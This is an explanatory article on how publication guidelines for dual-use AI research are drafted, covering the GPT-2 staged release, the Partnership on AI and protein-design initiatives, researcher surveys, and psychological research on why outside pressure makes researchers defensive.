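# Drafting Publication Guidelines for AI Research: Researcher Involvement and Resistance to Outside Pressure

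## What publication guidelines for AI research are and who has a stake in them

A publication guideline is a written rule or recommendation on whether, when and in what form researchers should release their work. In artificial intelligence (AI), that work may be a paper, code, a dataset or a trained model that other people can run. Researchers usually release their work openly, and for most research this is the right choice. But a small part of the research could help someone spread propaganda, break into computers or build a weapon. Since 2019, researchers, companies, conferences and governments have argued over how to handle that part and who should write the rules.

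### The GPT-2 release

The argument over publishing AI research took its present shape on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and can then generate text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned from 8 million web pages. With the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model with 117 million parameters, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the parameter values needed to run it. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision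 an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI released the rest in steps, which it called staged release. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security research. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. The partners tested what the model could do between releases. At the August stage, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples beforehand. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other groups had already released larger models. It is hard to tell from this whether the delay did any good, since the precaution may have worked or the model may never have been very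 dangerous.

Researchers disagreed about the decision from the start and continued to disagree. Some called it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, a coalition to which OpenAI belonged, thought the experiment was useful. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2 and released his version publicly, objected that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best available detectors of their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of a model so easy to copy, but thought it might set a precedent.

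OpenAI's limited release of GPT-2 set a precedent. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) lists others who followed it. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large version of Grover, a model that writes fake news so that researchers can study it. AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, reasoning that models of that size were already public. Connor Leahy, a self-described "curious hacker", rebuilt the full GPT-2 alone and planned to publish it, but decided against it to help a shared practice form. No rule required any of this, and the restraint did not always last. The Grover team sent the larger weights to researchers who emailed for them and released them to everyone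 after several months (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*).

### Norms, guidelines and the harms they address

These groups were trying out a publication norm, an expectation that members of a field share about release, whether or not it is written down. It ran against an older and much stronger norm of openness. Crootof traces that norm to the early leaders of machine learning, who created it deliberately so that others could check each advance and build on it. It still had force in 2018, when researchers protested against *Nature Machine Intelligence* because the new journal would be closed access. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite that protest and add that many leading conferences were coming to demand code and data as well. They also point out that practice never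 matched the ideal. Few groups always publish a fully runnable system, often for practical or commercial reasons. Google DeepMind, for example, later placed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers to keep competitors from benefiting (Fortune, 2026).

Dual-use research is research with legitimate purposes that someone could also use to cause harm. The category of "dual-use research of concern" comes from the life sciences, where it was used to manage work that could aid biological warfare, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) traces its extension to AI. Taken loosely, the category covers almost everything, since a general method for writing text or recognising images has many good and bad uses. A workable guideline therefore needs more criteria than whether misuse is possible. Crootof's list of questions includes how likely, large and lasting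 the harm would be, who would suffer it, and what the world would lose if the work stayed unpublished.

Publication guidelines of this kind concern the downstream consequences of research, meaning its effects on society after release. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) distinguishes these from two older concerns. Research integrity rules cover honesty and reproducibility, such as not inventing data and giving enough detail for others to repeat the work. Research ethics usually means protecting the people a study affects while it is under way, such as experimental participants or workers who label data. A paper can satisfy both sets of rules and still be useful to a propagandist. The institutional review boards that approve studies on people at American universities do not solve this problem, because they generally consider only risks to participants, and much privately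 funded AI research never comes before them.

The concerns can also conflict. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, calls for enough information to reproduce the results, which may include model weights. It also calls for safeguards and controlled use where a model carries a high risk of misuse, so an author with such a model has to reconcile the two requests.

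### What people disagree about

Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that few people in this debate value openness or caution absolutely. They argue that people usually weigh the two differently because they disagree about how large the harm is, whether withholding research works, and what future systems will need.

Publishing AI research can enable misuse, but restricting it can leave control over AI with a few rich laboratories and countries. The danger of misuse is still disputed, despite better evidence. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, describes in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) how her team tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The models were nearly as capable as the most advanced ones, and removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Once such a model is released, its developer can no longer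 enforce any safety control. But Guerra also stresses that getting information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack, and that nobody has a good test of the whole path. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds no public benchmark that measures whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI systems that carry out research by themselves.

People who doubt that withholding research works usually point out that others can replicate it. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had published a full-size model at that time, so several groups able to build one were holding back, but any one of them could have ended that restraint. Even a short delay can help if defenders use the time. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program warns the maker, who repairs it before the details are published. Shevlane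 and Dafoe show how heavily both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed from this practice, and they doubt that it carries over to AI research. A software repair often takes weeks and reaches users automatically, but there is no such update for readers who meet convincing fake text. They also argue that publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it.

Shevlane and Dafoe write that researchers who expect someone else to publish anyway should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice, but it makes sense only if others will follow it too, which is much of the case for having shared guidelines.

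People disagreed about future needs because they disagreed about how soon far more dangerous systems would arrive. If such systems were coming soon, it made sense to build procedures early, even if GPT-2 did not need them, but if they were decades away, the effort could wait. Events since then have supported those who wanted to prepare. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced on 30 September 2026 that it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now.

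### Who has a stake

A stakeholder, for present purposes, is anyone who must follow a guideline, enforce it, or live with the effects of the research it covers.

Authors know best what their work can do, where it fails, and how hard it would be to repeat. They can also change a project's direction early, before there is anything to withhold. They want to publish because their jobs, grants and reputations depend on it, and they fear that a slow review will let a rival publish first. They know less about how a method will behave once a police force or an election campaign uses it, because that takes knowledge from other fields.

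Reviewers and editors see many papers side by side and can tell a real advance from a small one, which helps them judge how much a paper adds to an existing danger. They also have little time and their venue's reputation to protect. In 2020 a large group of researchers published a letter to Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. After the letter was public, Springer replied that it had considered the paper but rejected it.

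Laboratories know things about their unreleased systems, and about how customers use the released ones, that no outsider knows. They want to keep some of this secret. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish.

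Funders can act earliest. Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* summarises a new American policy that requires researchers, institutions and federal agencies to assess the dangers of high-risk life-science research before it receives public money. Governments may also know things about hostile groups that laboratories don't, and they can force people to comply. But their rules can restrict the wrong people. In 2013, governments added export controls on intrusion software to an international arms-control arrangement. Critics complain that these controls hinder security researchers who need to share details of software flaws across borders.

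People affected by the technology also have a stake, such as someone a camera misidentifies or a voter who reads fabricated news. They know how the harm happens in practice, and they want protection or redress. Crootof asks whether they would even learn of an injury, let alone trace it to its source. They are the hardest group to include on a drafting committee because, when research is published, nobody can say exactly who they will be.

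### Degrees of participation and senses of "outside"

Researchers can be involved in a guideline through consultation, co-drafting, or deciding. In consultation, they comment on a text that others have largely finished. In co-drafting, those who will have to follow the rule help write it, and can change what it covers as well as how it reads. Deciding means having the final say. OpenAI consulted outsiders on its GPT-2 announcement. It thanked several of them for comments on drafts, including Crootof and Dafoe, who both later analysed the episode, but the decision stayed with OpenAI. The Partnership on AI's acknowledgements also list significant contributors separately from people who gave feedback.

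Researchers might also have the final say over publication rules and still have no vote on their own papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), for example, proposes that a named committee decide what researchers may withhold. For each restriction, its members would sign a form stating who could misuse the work, how plausible and how large the harm is, whether cutting some details would help, how much to disclose, and when to review the decision. Others could challenge the outcome.

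"Outside" needs the same care, because researchers who complain of outside pressure may mean different people. A conference reviewer is outside the research team but usually works in the same field. A virologist who assesses an AI model for biological risk is outside the field but is still a scientist and shares many of its habits. Legislators, journalists and campaign groups are outside science. Within AI, researchers can most readily study the effects of conference rules, which come from outside the team but inside the field. An author's response to a checklist devised by colleagues is weak evidence of how the same author would respond to a demand from a ministry. The longer histories of physics and biology offer better evidence of that.

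### Guidelines in force in 2026

Conference codes are the most visible publication guidelines. NeurIPS requires every author to complete a checklist that covers reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact, but it does not require a separate section on broader impacts. It refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Penalties for breaking its code can include revoking a paper's publication status and informing the author's institution. NeurIPS (2026) also recruited volunteer ethics reviewers for its 2026 meeting, to review up to five papers each. Other conferences adapt existing texts. In February, ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, drafted the code in its *Ethics* (2026). That code was inspired by the one from ICLR, another AI conference, which was in turn inspired by the Association for Computing Machinery's code for computing in general.

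It is debatable how much these codes govern release. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) complains that the major AI conferences neither assess dual-use risks systematically nor set conditions on publication. The complaint about conditions is a little harsh, given what NeurIPS asks of high-risk models, but the one about assessment is stronger because the NeurIPS code leaves it largely to authors to foresee and report harm.

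Laboratories mostly set their own terms, which now concern access to models more than the text of papers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted-access programmes that vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for science, in which vetted institutions would use sensitive AI research systems through a monitored connection.

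Binding law affects publication less directly. The European Union's AI Act exempts research from many duties, but *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that releasing a model or system, as AI researchers ordinarily do, may forfeit the exemption. If that reading is right, a law from outside science penalises the openness that AI researchers expect of each other. State review of AI research before publication is still only a proposal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations submit their results to a state authority before publishing them. It cites as precedents the American laws that classify nuclear weapons designs and allow the government to keep patent applications secret.

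## How AI researchers have been brought into drafting

People who want AI researchers to help write publication guidelines usually give three reasons: researchers know the work best, any policy depends on what they choose to disclose, and people accept rules more readily when they helped make them. These reasons support different amounts of involvement.

### The case for involving researchers

The Partnership on AI argued in its 2021 white paper that nobody knows more about AI research than the people who do it. But it also asks on its project page whether researchers are the right people to assess risk, since few have any training in it. Researchers' knowledge of the work is a good reason to include them on a drafting committee, but not to exclude everyone else.

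The argument from disclosure starts from the fact that a conference or funder can apply a rule only to what it knows about, and most of what it knows comes from authors. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to assess whether research is reproducible, includes a typical checklist with a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. The authors answered that the question did not apply because their method and dataset carried no such risk. They are probably right, but the form gives a reviewer only that sentence to go on.

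Papers on more dangerous subjects often disclose little too. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined research on AI agents that attack computer systems. It found that 57% of papers acknowledged that someone could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, and 7% documented that the researchers had weighed harms against benefits and reached a decision. For 43% of papers, the researchers released no code and did not say whether security was the reason, so an outsider cannot tell whether they were being careful or had not got round to it.

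This shows that guidelines need researchers' cooperation, but not that researchers should write them. Tax offices also depend on what people declare, and that isn't considered a reason for taxpayers to draft the tax code. But a tax office can check declarations against bank and employer records, while a conference has few comparable records, so it needs authors to be candid even when it couldn't detect dishonesty. Whether helping to draft the guidelines makes authors more candid depends on the third argument, that people accept rules they helped to make.

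Testing that argument requires comparing the behaviour of people who chose a rule with that of people who were given the same rule. The experience of drafting committees cannot settle it, because people who volunteer for a committee were probably willing to follow its rules anyway.

### The Partnership on AI project

The Partnership on AI spent about two years collecting views before it published its white paper on 6 May 2021. It held small consultations and public events, and studied how biologists and computer security researchers handle dangerous findings. It also asked for comments on draft materials on its project page, including questions for authors to ask themselves before publishing. In one, authors imagine that a research assistant comes to their desk with a look of dread two weeks after publication, and they have to work out what happened.

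Partnership on AI's feedback form, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, was open to anyone. People could rate 13 things the Partnership might do, from research on other fields to advocating regulation of AI publication, on a scale from actively harmful to personally useful. The white paper does not include a tally of the ratings, so readers cannot tell how much the answers shaped it.

On 13 and 20 May 2020 the Partnership held two workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group. The institute's staff then wrote their own report, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which included contributions from the participants. Some of its six recommendations were mild, such as longer page limits so that authors could include negative results. The report also recommended that all conferences require broader impact statements, which describe the work's possible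 good and bad effects on society, and that researchers publish their expected results before starting a project.

Its plan for peer review was much stricter. Each kind of risk would be weighted by how dangerous its consequences could be. A reviewer would score the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. If the average total across reviewers passed a set threshold, the venue could reject the paper at once, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter conditions. The scores would make decisions easier to compare, but they would still depend on guesses about likelihood.

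The institute also considered how such a system could go wrong. Strict rules might lead researchers to hide risky work, or hurt newcomers from countries with little AI research who did not know the rules. A company might suppress an embarrassing finding and call it responsible release. As a remedy, the institute proposed a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection, and a right of appeal for authors who suspected discrimination.

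The Partnership's last large event was a workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS conference on the broader impacts of AI research. Across all these meetings, it found no consensus. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their responsibility. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do, and those who agreed on the goal often disagreed strongly about how to reach it.

The white paper made six recommendations to three groups.

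| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report more in papers: the contribution and its motivation, the possible downstream consequences, and the computing power used |
| | 2. Make discussion of downstream consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | 3. Review these consequences early, starting with the first ideas for a project |
| | 4. Commend researchers who identify negative consequences |
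| Conferences and journals | 5. Have peer reviewers judge how well authors engage with the consequences |
| | 6. Set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be too risky to publish in full |

The Partnership kept the review of a paper's discussion of dangers separate from the review of the dangers themselves, because authors would learn to leave out the worst dangers if reviewers used their lists to decide whether to reject papers. Ordinary reviewers would judge only whether the discussion was thorough, much as they judge whether authors have read the earlier literature. A separate panel would judge the danger itself and look for ways to publish at least part of the work, such as cutting some details or sharing code only with vetted people.

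The Partnership also wanted the effort researchers put into discussing risks to match the size of the advance. A paper reporting a small improvement could cite someone else's discussion of the risks, while one reporting a breakthrough would have to include a full discussion of its own. This would spare most researchers from repeating the same general warnings, but the white paper admits that it could also tempt them to play down their results.

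### Who was in the room

Rosie Campbell, of the Partnership's staff, led the project and the writing. The acknowledgements credit nine outsiders with significant contributions. Two worked at Lancaster University, one at Google, one at the software company ServiceNow, one at the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* and one at a British government advisory centre. The other three came from organisations concerned with technology policy. Twenty more people gave feedback, including staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft. Their affiliations suggest that most of the nine study or advise on the effects of technology, while the big AI laboratories were better represented among the commenters. The process therefore involved researchers, but probably few of the sceptics who thought consequences were outside their job.

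The white paper explains why it began with researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals. They are closest to the research and well placed to change its culture, but they were also well represented among the Partnership's members and had been the most active in its meetings.

That choice seems to have affected the content. The paper lists funders, product managers and policymakers as part of the AI research world, but gives them no recommendations. It does not ask for regulation either, although the feedback form had raised the possibility. Several ideas that would need outside money or authority went into a chapter on further work, including an advisory body like the American board that advises on dangerous biological research, and a set of risk levels for AI research. People whom the technology might harm appear mainly as a source of advice for research leaders.

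The choice of groups is one possible explanation. Another is that the Partnership's participants disagreed so much that they would have struggled to agree on anything stronger. The paper warned that firms might discuss minor risks to distract from their main business, and suggested that authors disclose any edits their employer had made to a paper, so it did not simply protect the Partnership's member companies. But the disclosure suggestion also went into the chapter on further work.

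It is hard to show that the recommendations changed anything. The Partnership's project page lists no laboratory or conference that adopted them, and the white paper says that it does not represent the views of any member. Some conference rules resemble the white paper's advice, but this is weak evidence of influence because NeurIPS announced its checklist in March 2021, several weeks before the white paper came out. The Partnership praised the checklist as a step in the right direction, and the conference may well have influenced the white paper.

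### Asking the wider field

Surveys can reach researchers who would not volunteer for a committee. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

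Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should review work before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly. They were asked about a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing, which is much milder than a power to block papers. Eighty-four percent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model. So most did not consider withholding a model, which OpenAI had done, a breach of duty in itself.

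Survey respondents also rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers gave the highest ratings to scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, which averaged above 2, and they gave the Partnership on AI 1.89. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. The question was about AI in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence about publication rules. But they suggest that researchers would accept a rule from a scientific society more willingly than the same rule from a defence ministry, and that much of the public might prefer the ministry.

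These answers are now seven years old, and nobody seems to have asked the field about pre-publication review again. A newer survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), was about whether conferences should make reviews and rejected papers public. About 70% of its respondents thought releasing rejected papers with the authors' names could deter worthless AI-generated submissions, but people who want bad papers exposed may still object to having papers reviewed for harm.

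In 2024 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a scientific society for research on language technology, consulted its members directly. Vera Demberg of its executive board sent four questions to all of its special interest groups. She asked what harm each group's technology could do, how the group could raise awareness of that harm, whether any research topics were out of bounds, and which regulations applied. Emiel van Miltenburg, who chaired the group on language generation, passed the questions on to its members. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports the results.

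The anonymous survey took five to ten minutes and consisted mostly of open questions. It went to a mailing list of 400 to 500 people in October 2024, and 23 replied. Van Miltenburg says the respondents are presumably not representative. He defined dual use broadly, as any unintended consequence that harms people's lives, so the answers included deliberate misuse such as disinformation, scams and impersonation, but also the energy that models consume and the loss of work for writers.

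Only seven respondents said that some research topics were ethically or legally out of bounds, giving examples such as manipulative text and military applications. Two saw no point in the exercise, and one of them called the question about negative effects "ridiculous" and compared the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. Others wanted stricter rules than their field had, including ethical review of research proposals and enforceable guidelines for developers.

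Respondents also pointed out that researchers in industry may have no ethics board, so a conference that required a board's approval would unintentionally exclude them. An outside drafter could easily miss a problem like this, which researchers know about, and it emerged from a survey with only 23 replies. But the survey did not produce a guideline. Van Miltenburg suggested focus groups as a next step, and doubted that the group's board could speak to governments on behalf of members who disagreed with one another.

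### The protein designers' commitments

Researchers who use AI to design proteins went further and wrote their own commitments. New proteins can serve as medicines or vaccines, but the tools used to design them might also help someone design a toxin. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington invited biologists, ethicists, science publishers and White House science officials to a summit in Seattle. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering was the summit's "explicit model". Afterward, the institute announced a community effort to develop voluntary guidelines in *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023).

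The result was *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). More than 100 scientists from over 20 countries had signed it by its launch in March 2024, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. By April 2025, 186 had signed. Only researchers active in the field could sign, though anyone could join a separate list of supporters.

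The statement's signatories make ten commitments, including to evaluate the risks of their software, report concerning research practices and meet regularly to review dangers in the field. The most specific is to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for hazardous sequences. On publication, the signatories treat openness as the default, but suggest that developers assess their systems before release and limit access where they find a serious risk they cannot resolve. They also warn against overstating security risks as an excuse to limit open science.

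The signatories set themselves a firm duty about buying DNA and a much looser one about releasing software. This arrangement suited them because they could comply without holding back any of their own work. It also has a good scientific basis, since a protein design cannot hurt anyone until someone makes the protein.

Each signatory decides how it is appropriate to carry out the promises, the organisers do not intend to enforce them, and a signature does not bind the signatory's institution. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) called the statement a "crucial first step" but argued for governance beyond it. The early signers did not include researchers at Google DeepMind, which made the protein-structure program AlphaFold. A spokesperson pointed GeekWire to Google's own AI principles instead. By April 2025 the list included two people from the company.

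Some of the signatories have kept working on the details. In January 2025 scientists and policymakers met for a workshop that Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes as a continuation of the same effort. Three signatories, Jeffrey Gray, David Nannemann and Brian Weitzner, helped write the workshop's report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). The report recommends DNA screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences, a study of the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular meetings between scientists and policymakers. Members of the initiative have also called for reviews both before and after developers build a model.

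It is harder to find out whether the statement changed what anyone released. Microsoft, whose chief scientific officer signed it, restricted access to some data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences can evade DNA screening. EvolutionaryScale, which employs another signatory, offers its large ESM3 model only through an interface it controls, and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. But companies also have commercial reasons to hold models back. Google DeepMind, which was not represented among the early signatories, made a similar arrangement for AlphaFold 3, letting anyone use a version through an interface but only non-commercial researchers download the weights.

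*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models, of which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. This shows that a voluntary statement by fewer than 200 people can cover only a small part of the field. It does not show that the signatories broke their word, since the figure includes models from the whole field and most biological models pose no substantial risk.

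More detailed rules have since come from a process in which researchers had less control. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. They interviewed six developers and funders of biological tools and databases, consulted 15 more people on a first draft, and discussed a full draft at an online workshop, but wrote the final text alone. The protein designers had left decisions about release and access to each signatory, whereas this framework sorts tools by level of risk. Carter and Butchello recommend that developers release only the lowest-risk tools fully and openly. Users of riskier tools would have to show that they are legitimate, with easier checks for those who use a tool through a monitored interface.

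Researchers can also write specific proposals themselves. A 2025 summit marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar ended without a common text, and participants then spent three months drafting, revising and endorsing 27 appeals, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. In one appeal, more than 100 scientists asked for controls on the biological data that could give AI models dangerous abilities. Hanke and colleagues report that other work then developed this request into a scheme of five data levels, with stricter access at each level.

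The protein designers had promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen, but that promise could not stop buyers who had not signed it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and the leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter asking legislators to make DNA screening compulsory. FAI, a policy group that helped organise the letter, presents it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

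## Why outside pressure makes researchers defensive

The AI leaders who signed the letter on DNA screening asked for a law that would mainly bind other companies. Researchers are often less welcoming when someone else proposes a rule for their own work. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) argues that this reaction can determine whether a rule succeeds.

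Baum distinguishes between extrinsic measures, which use constraints or incentives to get researchers to act in a certain way even if they don't want to, and intrinsic measures, which make them want to. Regulations and institutional policies are extrinsic. People's reactions to extrinsic measures can help or hurt. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs work well with hardly any enforcement, but a ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest against the ban. Incentives can also meet resistance. American environmentalists promoted pollution taxes partly to appeal to industries that disliked constraints, but industry mostly avoided the taxes too.

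Baum points out that people usually introduce extrinsic measures because they assume that AI developers would not otherwise choose beneficial designs. Developers may notice that assumption and resent it. He suggests several intrinsic measures, such as sending messages through people developers respect, framing beneficial AI in an appealing way, and stigmatizing AI that is not beneficial. Little research existed on how to influence AI developers when he wrote, so he took his examples from other areas, such as environmental protection. These examples give a reason to expect resistance, but no estimate of how common or strong it would be.

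Defensiveness means responding to a demand by protecting one's freedom, competence or reputation instead of considering the demand itself. Psychologists and economists have studied several ways pressure can cause it, though mostly in non-scientists.

### Reactance

Reactance, an idea the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is the urge to restore a freedom that one feels is being taken away. It starts when people believe they are free to do something, such as posting their code as soon as a paper is finished, and then meet a demand that threatens this freedom. They become angry and think of objections, and they may then do what the rule forbids. If the consequences would be too serious, they can argue against the message or disparage its source instead. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* describes this response as an indirect result of reactance.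 In a dispute over publication, researchers might say that the people behind a rule know nothing about machine learning.

Psychologists usually measure reactance with questionnaires. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, people rated statements such as "The message tried to pressure me" and reported their anger and negative thoughts. *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* cites meta-analyses that link perceived threats to freedom with anger, negative thoughts and resistance.

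*Don't touch that dial* gives an idea of how large the effects can be, based on about 500 people's responses to messages about changes to smart thermostat settings. After allowing for other factors, differences in wording accounted for about 13% of the variation in how threatened people felt and about 8% of the variation in anger. People given no reason for the change scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on negative thoughts and about 0.3 higher on anger than people given a reason. The benefit of giving a reason did not clearly depend on the wording.

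Scientists care much more about publishing than people do about their thermostats, so a publication rule might provoke more reactance. But people only feel they are losing a freedom if they thought they had it. AI researchers are used to releasing their work openly, so they have more to lose than scientists in a weapons laboratory, who have always needed permission to publish.

### Threats to identity

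Most people want to see themselves as competent and decent. When a conference tells authors to describe the harm their work could do, some will think the requirement implies that they had not considered harm or did not care about it. They can protect their self-image by denying that the work is risky or deciding that the critics are ignorant.

*Atomist or Holist?* (2022) describes a case in which researchers would have good reason to object to an ethics review. Reviewers reject a paper on explaining a language model's behaviour because the model is unfair, even though the paper's contribution is the method of explanation, and exposing the unfairness shows that the method works. A researcher who has been through this may dismiss the next ethics reviewer, even one with a sound objection. *Atomist or Holist?* also warns that the rhetoric around ethics requirements can make data scientists defensive,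 because they fear that others will shun and suppress their ideas. This warning is based on argument and the authors' own experience of review, so it cannot show how many data scientists react this way.

Research on health messages offers better evidence that self-image matters, though not from scientists. In self-affirmation experiments, people think about a value important to them before reading an unwelcome message, such as one about their drinking. If they resist such messages to protect their self-image, strengthening it in some unrelated way should make them more receptive. A 2015 meta-analysis by Epton and colleagues found that self-affirmation raised acceptance of the message by 0.17 standard deviations and changes in behaviour by 0.32. These effects are fairly small, and following a publication rule, unlike heeding a health warning, means giving something up for the sake of strangers.

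If identity threat matters, Baum's suggestion of stigma is risky. Stigma might discourage a student from choosing a dangerous topic, but someone who has worked on that topic for ten years is more likely to defend it.

### Crowding out

Crowding out happens when an outside reward, penalty or control weakens a person's own motive to do something. Some researchers think carefully about misuse because they want to prevent it. If a conference makes a risk statement compulsory and checks it, these researchers may start to treat it as paperwork and write only what the checker looks for.

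Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments on rewards in a 1999 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, the experimenter pays people to work on an interesting puzzle, then leaves them alone and measures how long they continue without pay. People rewarded for completing the task continued for less time than people who received nothing, by 0.36 standard deviations. Praise increased the time by 0.33 standard deviations. The subjects were mostly children and college students doing enjoyable tasks. Few people write risk statements for fun, so a rule requiring them can't reduce enjoyment much, though it might weaken a sense of duty in a similar way.

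Falk and Kosfeld tested control more directly in 2006, using a laboratory game with Swiss students. One player, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give to another player, the principal, who received double that number. The principal could require a minimum or leave the choice entirely to the agent. When the principal had the option to require at least 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 if the principal used it and 23 if not. Many agents saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

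In a study published in 2012, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the game with 476 students and found a weaker effect. Some agents again gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, but the loss was usually too small to make control a bad choice. A minimum also forces selfish agents to give more, which can offset the loss. A compulsory risk statement could likewise lower the effort of the most careful authors and raise that of the most careless, so its overall effect would depend on how many there are of each.

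### Unfair procedures

Procedural justice is how fair people think the process behind a decision is, as distinct from the result. *Weaponizing the Appraisal* summarises the criteria that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed for it. He held that decision-makers should apply a procedure consistently and without bias, use accurate information, correct their mistakes, represent the people affected and respect ethical standards. Later researchers added that people also judge whether decision-makers treat them with respect and explain decisions properly.

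People may accept losing under a fair procedure, but they feel less obliged to obey when they think the procedure was unfair. Relias Media's *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* describes a survey in which investigators sent in accounts of conflicts over research rules. One infraction, adapted for publication, involved an investigator who could not get a study approved and felt his institutional review board had mistreated him. Cases like this show how a grievance might lead to rule-breaking, but not how often it does, because investigators volunteered them.

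Researchers have studied fairness among scientists more thoroughly than the other mechanisms. *Scientists’ Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors* (Martinson, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used a 2002 survey of more than 3,200 early- and mid-career American scientists supported by the National Institutes of Health. Those who felt unfairly treated were more likely to report behaviour that compromised the integrity of their research. The study also considered whether unfairness would matter more when it threatened someone's identity as a scientist, which would mean that two of the mechanisms were acting together.

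For *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (2010), Martinson's team mailed a survey to 5,000 randomly selected faculty members in biomedical and social science departments at 50 leading American universities. Faculty who thought their workplace was fair reported more "ideal" behaviour and less misconduct than those who felt unfairly treated. The link between perceived unfairness and misconduct was stronger among faculty who were overcommitted to work.

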